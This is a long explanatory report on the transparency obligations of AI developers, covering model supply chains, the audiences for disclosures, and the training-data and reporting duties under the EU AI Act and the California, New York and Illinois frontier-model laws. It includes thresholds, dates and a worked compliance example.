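# Transparency obligations for AI developers: disclosing how models are built, tested and deployed, and holding suppliers to the same standard

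## What AI developers are asked to explain, and to whom

Transparency obligations for AI developers are rules and contract terms that require companies to describe how they build, test and release their AI models. A developer here is a company that trains a model or substantially modifies one; European Union law uses the word "provider". Some obligations come from legislation and others from customers, and developers also publish a good deal voluntarily. Most developers buy data, human labour, computing and sometimes a whole existing model from other firms, so a developer that has to account for its model needs matching information from those suppliers.

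In AI research, "transparency" can also mean explainability, which tries to work out why a model gave a particular answer, such as why a lender's system turned down one applicant. Disclosure concerns the company's conduct: what data it used, what tests it ran, and on what terms it released the model. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) calls this "transparency as disclosure" and names buyers, users and the general public as its recipients. A developer could publish its entire training set and still be unable to explain one odd answer, or keep its data sources secret while its model gives tidy reasons for its answers. Most of the duties that legislators have placed on developers concern conduct.

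### How developers make a model

A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of making one into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

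The developer first gathers text, images, audio and computer code, much of it from the internet. Workers then remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and put the rest into a standard format. In the next stage, called pre-training, the developer feeds the data through a neural network, a program made of many small, connected calculating units. When the network makes a mistake, such as predicting the wrong next word in a document, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but which the developer has not yet adapted to a particular use.

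Post-training adapts the model to its intended use, and takes less computing but far more human work than pre-training. Paid data labellers, called annotators, write sample answers or judge which of several answers is better, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers increasingly also use synthetic data (examples generated by software). Some train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which makes the stronger model's maker in effect a data supplier. Developers alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

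A finished model is one component of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is the system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Systems may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Anyone reading a test result therefore needs to know whether the developer tested the model alone or the whole system.

A developer may release a model in its own product, let other companies' software send requests to it through an application programming interface (API), or publish the weights for anyone to download. Some models are never released outside the company that made them. After release, the developer gathers feedback, fixes faults and updates the system, so a description that was accurate at release may be wrong within months.

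The table below lists the main facts that arise as developers build, test and deploy a model. Most appear either in the inventory of data disclosures in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) or among the indicators that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses to score companies on openness.

| Stage | Facts an outsider may ask for | Other firms that may hold them |
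|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, dates, licences, personal or copyrighted content, filtering steps | Data sellers, publishers |
| Pre-training | Model size, amount of computing, hardware, duration, energy use | Cloud computing firms |
| Post-training | Instructions to annotators and their pay; synthetic data and the model that generated it | Annotation firms, other developers |
| Testing | Tests, conditions, scores, presence of test questions in the training data | Outside testers |
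| Building the system | Filters, tools and other models in the product | Software suppliers |
| Release and after | Forms of access, permitted uses, version changes, faults, actual use | Cloud platforms, business customers |

Developers can publish much of this if they choose. The developer of *Olmo 3* (2025) released the 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) on which it pre-trained its base model, along with a cleaned source pool of 9 trillion. Such disclosure is unusual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least about models used only internally. The report acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information.

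### The supply chain

The right-hand column of the table matters because a developer may not know the answer to a question about its own model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company makes a base language model, and a second, which sells the app, tunes that model on patient records from two hospitals. Four organisations have already contributed, and the supply chain extends further in both directions.

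Upstream, the base-model maker may have bought text from data sellers and hired annotators through firms such as Scale AI or Mercor, and it probably rented computing from a cloud company. A specialist firm in the middle may tune the base model for medical language and sell the result to the app company. The app company is a downstream developer, meaning it builds its own product on someone else's model. The clinic that buys the app, the doctor who relies on its summary and the patient whose words it records are further downstream. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places firms like the app company at the boundary between AI systems and the public, where they heavily influence how people understand models that the firms did not make.

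Suppose the clinic asks whether the app handles strong accents, and whether the hospitals' patients agreed to this use of their records. The app company can test the app with accented speech and ask the hospitals about consent. It is much less likely to learn what the base-model maker's suppliers did. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a firm generally knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows those suppliers' suppliers, and seldom knows about anyone further up the chain. If one hospital's records had already reached the base-model maker by another route, the app might be overconfident about cases that resemble them, and the app company would have no reason to look for the fault.

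An engineer who has only the finished model cannot easily tell which datasets or earlier models went into it, because training blends them together. That information is lost unless somebody records it when each component changes hands and passes it on. This is the practical case for extending disclosure duties to suppliers.

Outsiders see even less of who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map these relationships. They started from 36 model companies, ran automated searches and extracted relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations, many with several roles. For example, a cloud provider may also train models and sell applications. The network misses private deals, which more searching would not find because they leave no trace in public documents.

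### Three audiences

Business customers, regulators and the public all ask developers for information, but they have different decisions to make with it.

A business customer has to decide whether to buy a model, and for which tasks. The app company in the example would want error rates on medical speech, a list of uses the developer advises against, some assurance about the data's licences, and warning before the model changes. It can negotiate for this information and promise to keep it confidential. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says that without such transparency, businesses find it harder to know whether they can safely build on a commercial model.

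Regulators decide whether a developer has complied with the law, whether to investigate it, and what the next rule should require. They can often see material that the developer would never publish. Rishi Bommasani, who led work on the index at Stanford, argued at its launch that without transparency "regulators can't even pose the right questions" about copyright, labour or energy use.

The public is the most mixed of the three. It includes the patient deciding whether to let the app record a consultation and the doctor deciding how far to trust its summary. It also includes people who never use the product, such as a writer who wants to know whether a developer copied her books. Journalists and academic researchers are a small part of this group, but they are especially important because they read the long documents that most people do not.

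Survey evidence suggests that current transparency practice serves ordinary users worst. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI models or products, and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of users said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Only 32% of users knew of model cards, compared with 76% of builders. Developers publish these documents with a model to describe its properties, tests and limits. The survey figures are a rough guide because the sample was not random, and the researchers found most of the policymakers through personal contacts. The "builders" group also mixes people who make models with people who buy them.

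In the same survey, the information people wanted also depended on the decision they faced. The share of users who wanted to know a chatbot's limits rose from 12% when they imagined asking a low-stakes question to 44% when they imagined asking about their health. When builders imagined choosing between models, the share who put at least one fact about governance, such as independent audits or training data, among their top three requests rose from 56% to 77%. A single document is unlikely to suit everyone. For the transcription app, the clinic might want a table of error rates by accent, the regulator might want the test procedure and raw results, and the patient might want a two-sentence explanation in plain language.

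### From research proposals to legal duties

The documents that developers publish today descend from two research proposals made in 2018. One, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018), observed that every electronic component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and that machine learning had no equivalent for data. It proposed questions for dataset creators about each stage of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions were worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and the paper advised against automating the process, because datasheets were meant to make creators think as well as to help other people choose a suitable dataset. The paper also stated that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

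*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the counterpart for models. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Their model card was a one- or two-page record of who made the model, what it should and should not be used for, and how well it performed. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, so the card called for separate results by group and by combinations of groups. It also had a section on training data, but even this first proposal allowed for leaving that information out, noting that it "may not be possible to provide in practice".

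Both ideas spread quickly. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that by 2025 each paper had more than 2,000 citations and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, had adopted model cards. Official and corporate statements of principle also called for transparency. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, more than any other principle, though the guidelines differed greatly on what a company should disclose.

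For a few years, developers of large language models also published fairly detailed technical papers, which typically gave the size of the training data. That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's exam results at length but withheld its size, hardware, computing, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used a performance curve in OpenAI's report to estimate that the model was trained on about 28 trillion tokens, when the largest dataset any developer had reported was 1.4 trillion, but nobody outside the company could check the estimate.

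The risk of copyright lawsuits gave developers another reason not to disclose their training data. An author who wants to sue can use a detailed list of training sources as evidence, and settlements can be large. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic settled Bartz v. Anthropic for $1.5 billion in 2025. Companies rarely give this risk as their motive, so it is hard to judge how much it influences them. In 2024, legislators began to make some disclosure compulsory, starting with the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which both require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

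### A test of meaningful disclosure

A developer can comply with a transparency rule by publishing information that nobody can use. A stricter standard is that a specified reader can find, understand, check and act on the disclosure.

The standard has a forerunner in science policy, the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which dealt with how researchers should share data. A member of its working group wrote in *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable. The writer warned that large-scale disclosure does not usually meet these criteria, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. The Society's definitions, reprinted in *A decadal view of biodiversity informatics*, add that data must differ for different audiences, so the test has to specify who the data is for. Scientists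 want to reuse data, but buyers, regulators and patients want to make decisions, so the test replaces reuse with "act on it".

Disclosures are harder to make checkable than to make findable and understandable, though the survey figures on model cards show that developers often fail to do even the latter two for ordinary users. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether annotators received the pay that the developer reported. A regulator or an independent assessor can check on behalf of readers who cannot, such as a patient taking a speech test, provided that the developer has kept the records and lets the assessor see them.

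*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) includes the possibility of action in its definition of meaningful transparency. One of its examples is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where workers could not share information about the clients who hired them. A separate site, Turkopticon, exposed clients who behaved badly, and workers used it to push collectively for better jobs. A disclosure can pass this test even when the developer has behaved badly. A company that admits to underpaying its annotators has made an adequate disclosure, but someone else must then act on it.

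OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT-4 on publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from third parties. A novelist who wonders whether her books were included can understand this statement but cannot check it. Because it names no book, website or seller, it also gives her little basis for asking for payment or going to court. The statement is slightly more useful to a business customer. Publicly available data is not necessarily licensed, so the customer has grounds to ask OpenAI for contractual protection against copyright claims before building anything on the model.

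## Working out which disclosure duties apply

Five laws set most of the disclosure duties for developers of general-purpose models in the EU and the United States: the EU's AI Act, California's AB 2013 on training data and SB 53 on frontier models, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 defines frontier models as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and the New York and Illinois laws follow it closely. A company can find its duties by asking, in order, whether it is a developer under each law, how much computing the model took, how much revenue the company has, where it offers the model, and whether it has published the weights. The answers can differ between models, and the answer on revenue can change every January.

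### Who counts as a developer

A company that trains a model and releases it under its own name is a developer. A company is also a developer under the AI Act if it pays someone else to build a model and then markets it under its own brand, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. When several organisations build a model together, the coordinator is usually the developer, according to the law firm Freshfields.

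Companies that tune another firm's model are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a developer when its changes use more than one third of the computing that went into training the original model. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. The Commission expects most tuning to fall below the one-third limit. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

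To apply this rule, the modifier needs to know how much computing the original model took, but many developers keep that figure secret. According to Freshfields, if the modifier cannot even estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models in the EU's highest risk class and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. This substitute limit can be far lower than one based on the real figure, so a modifier could become a regulated developer because the base model's maker did not disclose it. A modifier should therefore record its estimate and how it reached it.

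AB 2013 covers many more modifiers. It applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune models (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*), and it has no computing threshold. The statute counts an update as substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, so the amount of computing used doesn't determine whether a tuning run qualifies.

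SB 53 is much narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. On a plain reading, a firm that lightly tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it did not use that much computing power itself. The words "intends to use" mean that a company can become a frontier developer before it finishes training.

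### How much computing the model took

Legislators use the amount of computing used in training as a rough measure of a model's capability because developers can estimate it before training starts. They measure it in arithmetic operations, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as many operations.

In the EU, the lower threshold is 10^23 operations, about the computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The European Commission treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, so many modest models qualify. The Commission can exclude a model above the threshold if it is too specialised, and include one below it if it is versatile enough.

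The AI Act itself sets the higher EU threshold, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model does not pose systemic risk, but if the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

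California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later tuning as well as the original training run. The developer of a model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations would therefore have the AI Act's full set of duties but none under the three state frontier laws.

These numbers may change. The AI Act empowers the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) predicts that the definitions will probably expand. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, so any change now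 needs a new vote.

The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. At present they often cannot, because developers can keep the amount of computing used in training secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### Revenue and place

Revenue matters only under the three frontier laws. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer therefore counts as large if its parent company's revenue was above that amount.

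A smaller frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and publish a frontier framework, which describes how it assesses and limits such risks. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the committee lists the increase among several changes made in response to opponents. A start-up could now spend hundreds of millions of investors' dollars on training a frontier model and still have to publish only the short report, as long as its revenue stayed below the threshold.

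The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering the model as a download, through an API or inside an app counts as placing it on the market. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer based outside the EU normally also has to appoint a representative there. AB 2013 applies when a system becomes publicly available to Californians. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

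Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets no computing threshold and no fines. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. The Act doesn't require a company that releases a model in Japan to publish anything like the EU's training-data summary, though other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

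### Whether the weights are open

Publishing a model's weights can reduce a developer's duties in the EU, but only under strict conditions. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, architecture and usage information. The developer also cannot charge for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses the exemption if it requires payment for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access for any purpose other than security. Many models called "open" would fail one of these conditions.

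A developer that qualifies for the exemption does not have to prepare a technical file for regulators or documentation for downstream developers, and one based outside the EU does not have to appoint an EU representative. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

The AI Act normally entitles a downstream developer to information about the model it builds on, but the maker of an exempt open model owes it nothing beyond what is already public. The rationale is that openness itself provides transparency. That argument is fair for architecture and weights, which anyone can inspect, but much weaker for training data, which nobody can reconstruct from the weights.

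The American laws have no comparable exemption. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so an open-weight release counts as deployment.

### What is due, and from when

The table sets out the duties as they stand in December 2026. The frontier laws also require incident reports, with different deadlines.

| Law | Who | What | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
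| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market (usually above 10^23 operations) | Technical file for regulators; information for downstream developers; copyright policy; public training-data summary | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market before that date, 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25, or designated) | All of the above, plus model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |
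| California AB 2013 | Developers and substantial modifiers of generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and publicly available to Californians | Documentation of training data, on the developer's website | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26) | Short transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers (also above $500 million in revenue) | Fuller transparency report; frontier framework; confidential summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
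| New York RAISE Act | Same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar documents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two groups | Disclosure statement from large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Frontier framework; annual independent audit | 1 January 2028 |

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that it did not affect the duties of general-purpose model developers. Some companies may have assumed that it postponed everything. The firm advises developers to check which of their models are already covered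 and to record their reasoning. A company that released one model in July 2025 and its successor that September must already have the required documents for the successor, but has until August 2027 to produce them for the older model.

AB 2013 is stricter about older products. Its disclosure duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022, according to a legislative digest on CalMatters, a news organisation's site that tracks California bills. A company may therefore have to describe data it gathered years before anyone required it to keep records.

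New York's law changed substantially after the governor signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. Summaries written before the amendment can mislead. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains a threshold for a "large developer", a term that the current text has replaced with "large frontier developer".

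Illinois law does not clearly state when transparency reports are first due. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* expressly delays the framework and the audit until 2028, but gives no separate date for transparency reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed, also gives 2028 as the start date for those reports.

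That reading makes sense for the risk summaries, which depend on assessments under a framework that the Act does not yet require. It is harder to defend for the basic report, because the legislature set a later date where it wanted one. The cautious course is to publish from January 2027. A developer that complies with SB 53 will already have almost all the content, though Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

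### Signing the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the documents it requires in general terms, so independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to supply the detail. The Code was published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The transparency chapter includes the Model Documentation Form, which sorts facts about a model by who may see them.

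The Code is voluntary, and developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign it. Signing affects how a developer shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code, which the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted as adequate. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A non-signatory has to devise its own method and convince the Commission that it is good enough. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also list, among the documents to submit, a report from each non-signatory on how it intends to comply.

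Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also treated early signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Code may be temporary, because the Act lets developers rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Following that standard would put developers in a stronger position, because they would be legally presumed to comply on the points it covers.

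By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

Meta and the Chinese companies have released some of the most widely used open-weight models. Because they are absent, firms that build on those models cannot count on receiving a completed Model Documentation Form, even where the AI Act entitles them to the information in it.

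### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI, but all four state laws in the table survive. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, Davis Wright Tremaine reports, directs federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard".

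An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. States continued to legislate after the order, with New York amending its law and Illinois passing a new one within seven months. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, verified on 10 November 2026, still gave 1 January 2027 as the New York statute's effective date.

The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can each let developers follow designated federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. These clauses do not cover transparency reports or frameworks. Illinois lets a federal law substitute for its Act more broadly, but only if that law also requires independent audits. For now, a developer that delays its state disclosures hoping for federal relief is taking a legal risk.

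### A worked example: tuning an open-weight model

Suppose a firm takes an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 x 10^24 operations, fine-tunes it on its own data, and offers the result to the public in the EU and California under its own name. A third of the compute used to train the original model is 1 x 10^24 operations.

If the tuning takes 2 x 10^23 operations, the firm has used one fifteenth of the original amount. That is well below the EU limit, so the firm has no duties under Article 53, although it may have other duties under the AI Act for the product it builds. This result depends on the firm knowing the original figure or being able to estimate it. If it could do neither, the limit would fall to a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 x 10^22, and the same tuning run would use six times that amount.

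If the tuning takes 1.2 x 10^24 operations, the firm has used two fifths of the original amount and becomes a developer under the AI Act. It needs a copyright policy, a public summary of the data it added, and documentation of its changes for regulators and downstream developers. If it releases the tuned model under a free licence that meets the open-source conditions, it no longer needs the documentation, but it still needs the policy and the summary. The two rounds of training total 4.2 x 10^24 operations, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so Article 55 does not apply unless the Commission designates the model.

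SB 53 does not apply in either case. Even if the firm had to count the original training as its own, the total would be about 4% of the 10^26 threshold, and its revenue would make no difference. The same is true in New York and Illinois.

AB 2013 could apply in both cases, because it depends on whether the tuning materially changed the system. If the firm taught a general model to draft legal contracts, for example, it would have trouble arguing that the change wasn't material. It would then have to post documentation of its training data. The digest refers to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which clearly includes the firm's own tuning data. It is less certain whether this also includes the data used to train the original model, and the firm may have no way of finding out what that data was.

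## Describing the training data

A firm that tunes a model and sells it in both the EU and California may have to describe its data twice, once on the European Commission's template and once covering the twelve topics in AB 2013. Neither law requires a list of the individual works in the data, so the firm has to decide how much detail makes its summary useful.

### The EU template

The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pre-training to final tuning. It does not cover documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

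In the first part, the developer identifies itself and its model, names any existing model it started from, and ticks one of three bands to report how much data it used. For text, the bands are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion, so the top of the middle band is ten thousand times the bottom. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed exact figures, criticises the approximate ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The Commission regards the precise mix of data as commercially sensitive. The developer must also describe the types of content and the languages covered, and say when it last acquired data.

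The second part covers sources, and the required detail depends on where the data came from. The developer must name and link to every large dataset that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, for example) that the developer used. The developer measures this after filtering and cannot split a dataset to keep the pieces under the limit. If it used only part of a large dataset, it explains how it chose that part. A general description is enough for smaller public datasets.

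For data licensed from copyright holders, the developer states only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the copyright holders are parties to the contracts. That makes sense for a publisher, but less for the authors it represents, who may never have seen the contract. For other private data, such as collections bought from brokers, the developer gives names only if they are already public.

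The rules are stricter for data the developer scraped itself. The developer must name its crawlers (programs that visit web pages and copy them), describe how they handle paywalls and opt-out signals, and give the collection period and the kinds of site visited. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this rule. On the most natural reading, a company that scraped two million domains would list 200,000, which it can do in a downloadable file.

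The domain list has a large gap. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that gets its web text there has to provide the dataset's name and a link but doesn't have to list any domains. Two developers could therefore train on the same web pages but have to disclose very different amounts of information about them.

The developer then states, yes or no, whether it trained on users' conversations with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used synthetic data, it names the general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and describes any other models that did. A final heading covers all other data, such as scanned books and examples written by annotators.

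The third part covers opt-outs and illegal content. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners often do this through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The developer describes which opt-out signals it honoured, including for data that other firms collected. It also describes in general terms how it kept out illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images.

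The developer must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would materially change the summary. According to the European Commission, one summary can cover several models only if their summaries would have identical content. Developers of models released before August 2025 may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap.

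### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 does not prescribe a format, so a developer can post a table, an essay or a few paragraphs, as long as the text covers the topics on the right of this comparison.

| Subject | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One of three bands for each kind of data | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Content | Types of content and languages | Types of data points |
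| Sources | Large public datasets, crawlers and top domains by name; general descriptions of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Copyright | Opt-outs honoured; mentioned in some dataset descriptions | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Licences | Whether rights holders licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| People | Use of data from the developer's own users | Whether the data includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information |
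| Processing | Opt-outs and removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
| Dates | Latest acquisition; period of crawling | Period of collection; date of first use |
| Synthetic data | Whether used, and which models produced it | Whether used |
| Purpose | Purpose of the crawlers | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose |

California asks developers some direct questions that the EU does not, such as whether their data includes copyrighted works. But an author learns little from a "yes", because almost any large collection of web text includes some. The EU template is more useful where it requires developers to name sources.

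Shen and colleagues trace how the California bill became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility, a committee changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and the Senate version allowed general ranges instead of exact counts. The first disclosures were as general as that wording allowed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI nonetheless sued to block the law.

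### Which disclosure answers which question

Shen and colleagues distinguish two levels of data disclosure. At level 1, developers describe either the data itself (1a) or its supply chain (1b), such as who collected it, under what licence and for what pay. At level 2, outsiders get access to the data and can check whether it contains a particular document (2a), inspect part of it (2b), or inspect all of it (2c).

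The researchers then worked out the minimum disclosure that each purpose requires. The table puts some of their purposes as questions.

| Question | Minimum disclosure | Can the reader check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data contain personal information? | Description of the data and its collection (1a, 1b) | A regulator may need the data itself |
| Was my book used? | Yes-or-no query (2a) | Not without access to the data |
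| Did the developer have licences? | Description of the supply chain (1b) | Regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
| Is the data representative of the population? | A large random sample, or all of it (2b, 2c) | Yes, if the sample is genuine |
| Did the developer remove test questions? | Description of processing (1a) | The model's behaviour may reveal large omissions |
| Were these particular test questions in the data? | Yes-or-no query (2a) | Not fully without access to the data |
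| Did annotators get fair pay? | Description of the supply chain (1b) | Customers cannot; regulators may rely on complaints |

The EU template and AB 2013 both require only descriptions of the training data. Shen and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between a law's aims and the content it requires the "specification gap". The AI Act's summary, for example, is meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but a developer can complete the template without telling any author whether it used her work. The EU domain list comes closest to providing this information, since a newspaper could look for its own website and, if it appears, ask the developer about it. But a novelist whose book the developer obtained in a collection of pirated files would learn nothing from the list.

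More access to the training data doesn't always show whether a model is biased, either. A sample can show that a dataset includes text from few speakers of a language, but the developer may have given that text extra weight during training. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A hospital choosing a model would do better to look at results for its own patient groups, using the data description to identify where problems are likely.

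### The argument over listing every work

AB 412, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on and to respond to copyright owners who ask about their own works. Opponents say developers could not comply.

The objection is reasonable, because copyright arises as soon as somebody creates a work, and no register contains every protected text or picture. A developer with trillions of tokens of web text would have to work out who owns each blog post and forum comment. Limiting the duty to registered works would make the task smaller, but the developer would still have to match the register against its data. The European Commission also declined to demand a work-by-work list, reasoning that the AI Act requires only a summary.

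Authors also have a strong case for disclosure, because developers and data brokers hold the evidence of what went into a model. In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) examined 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States. None created a general duty to credit authors whose works are used in training. He describes the EU's training data summary as the only routine way for copyright holders to learn whether a developer respected their opt-outs.

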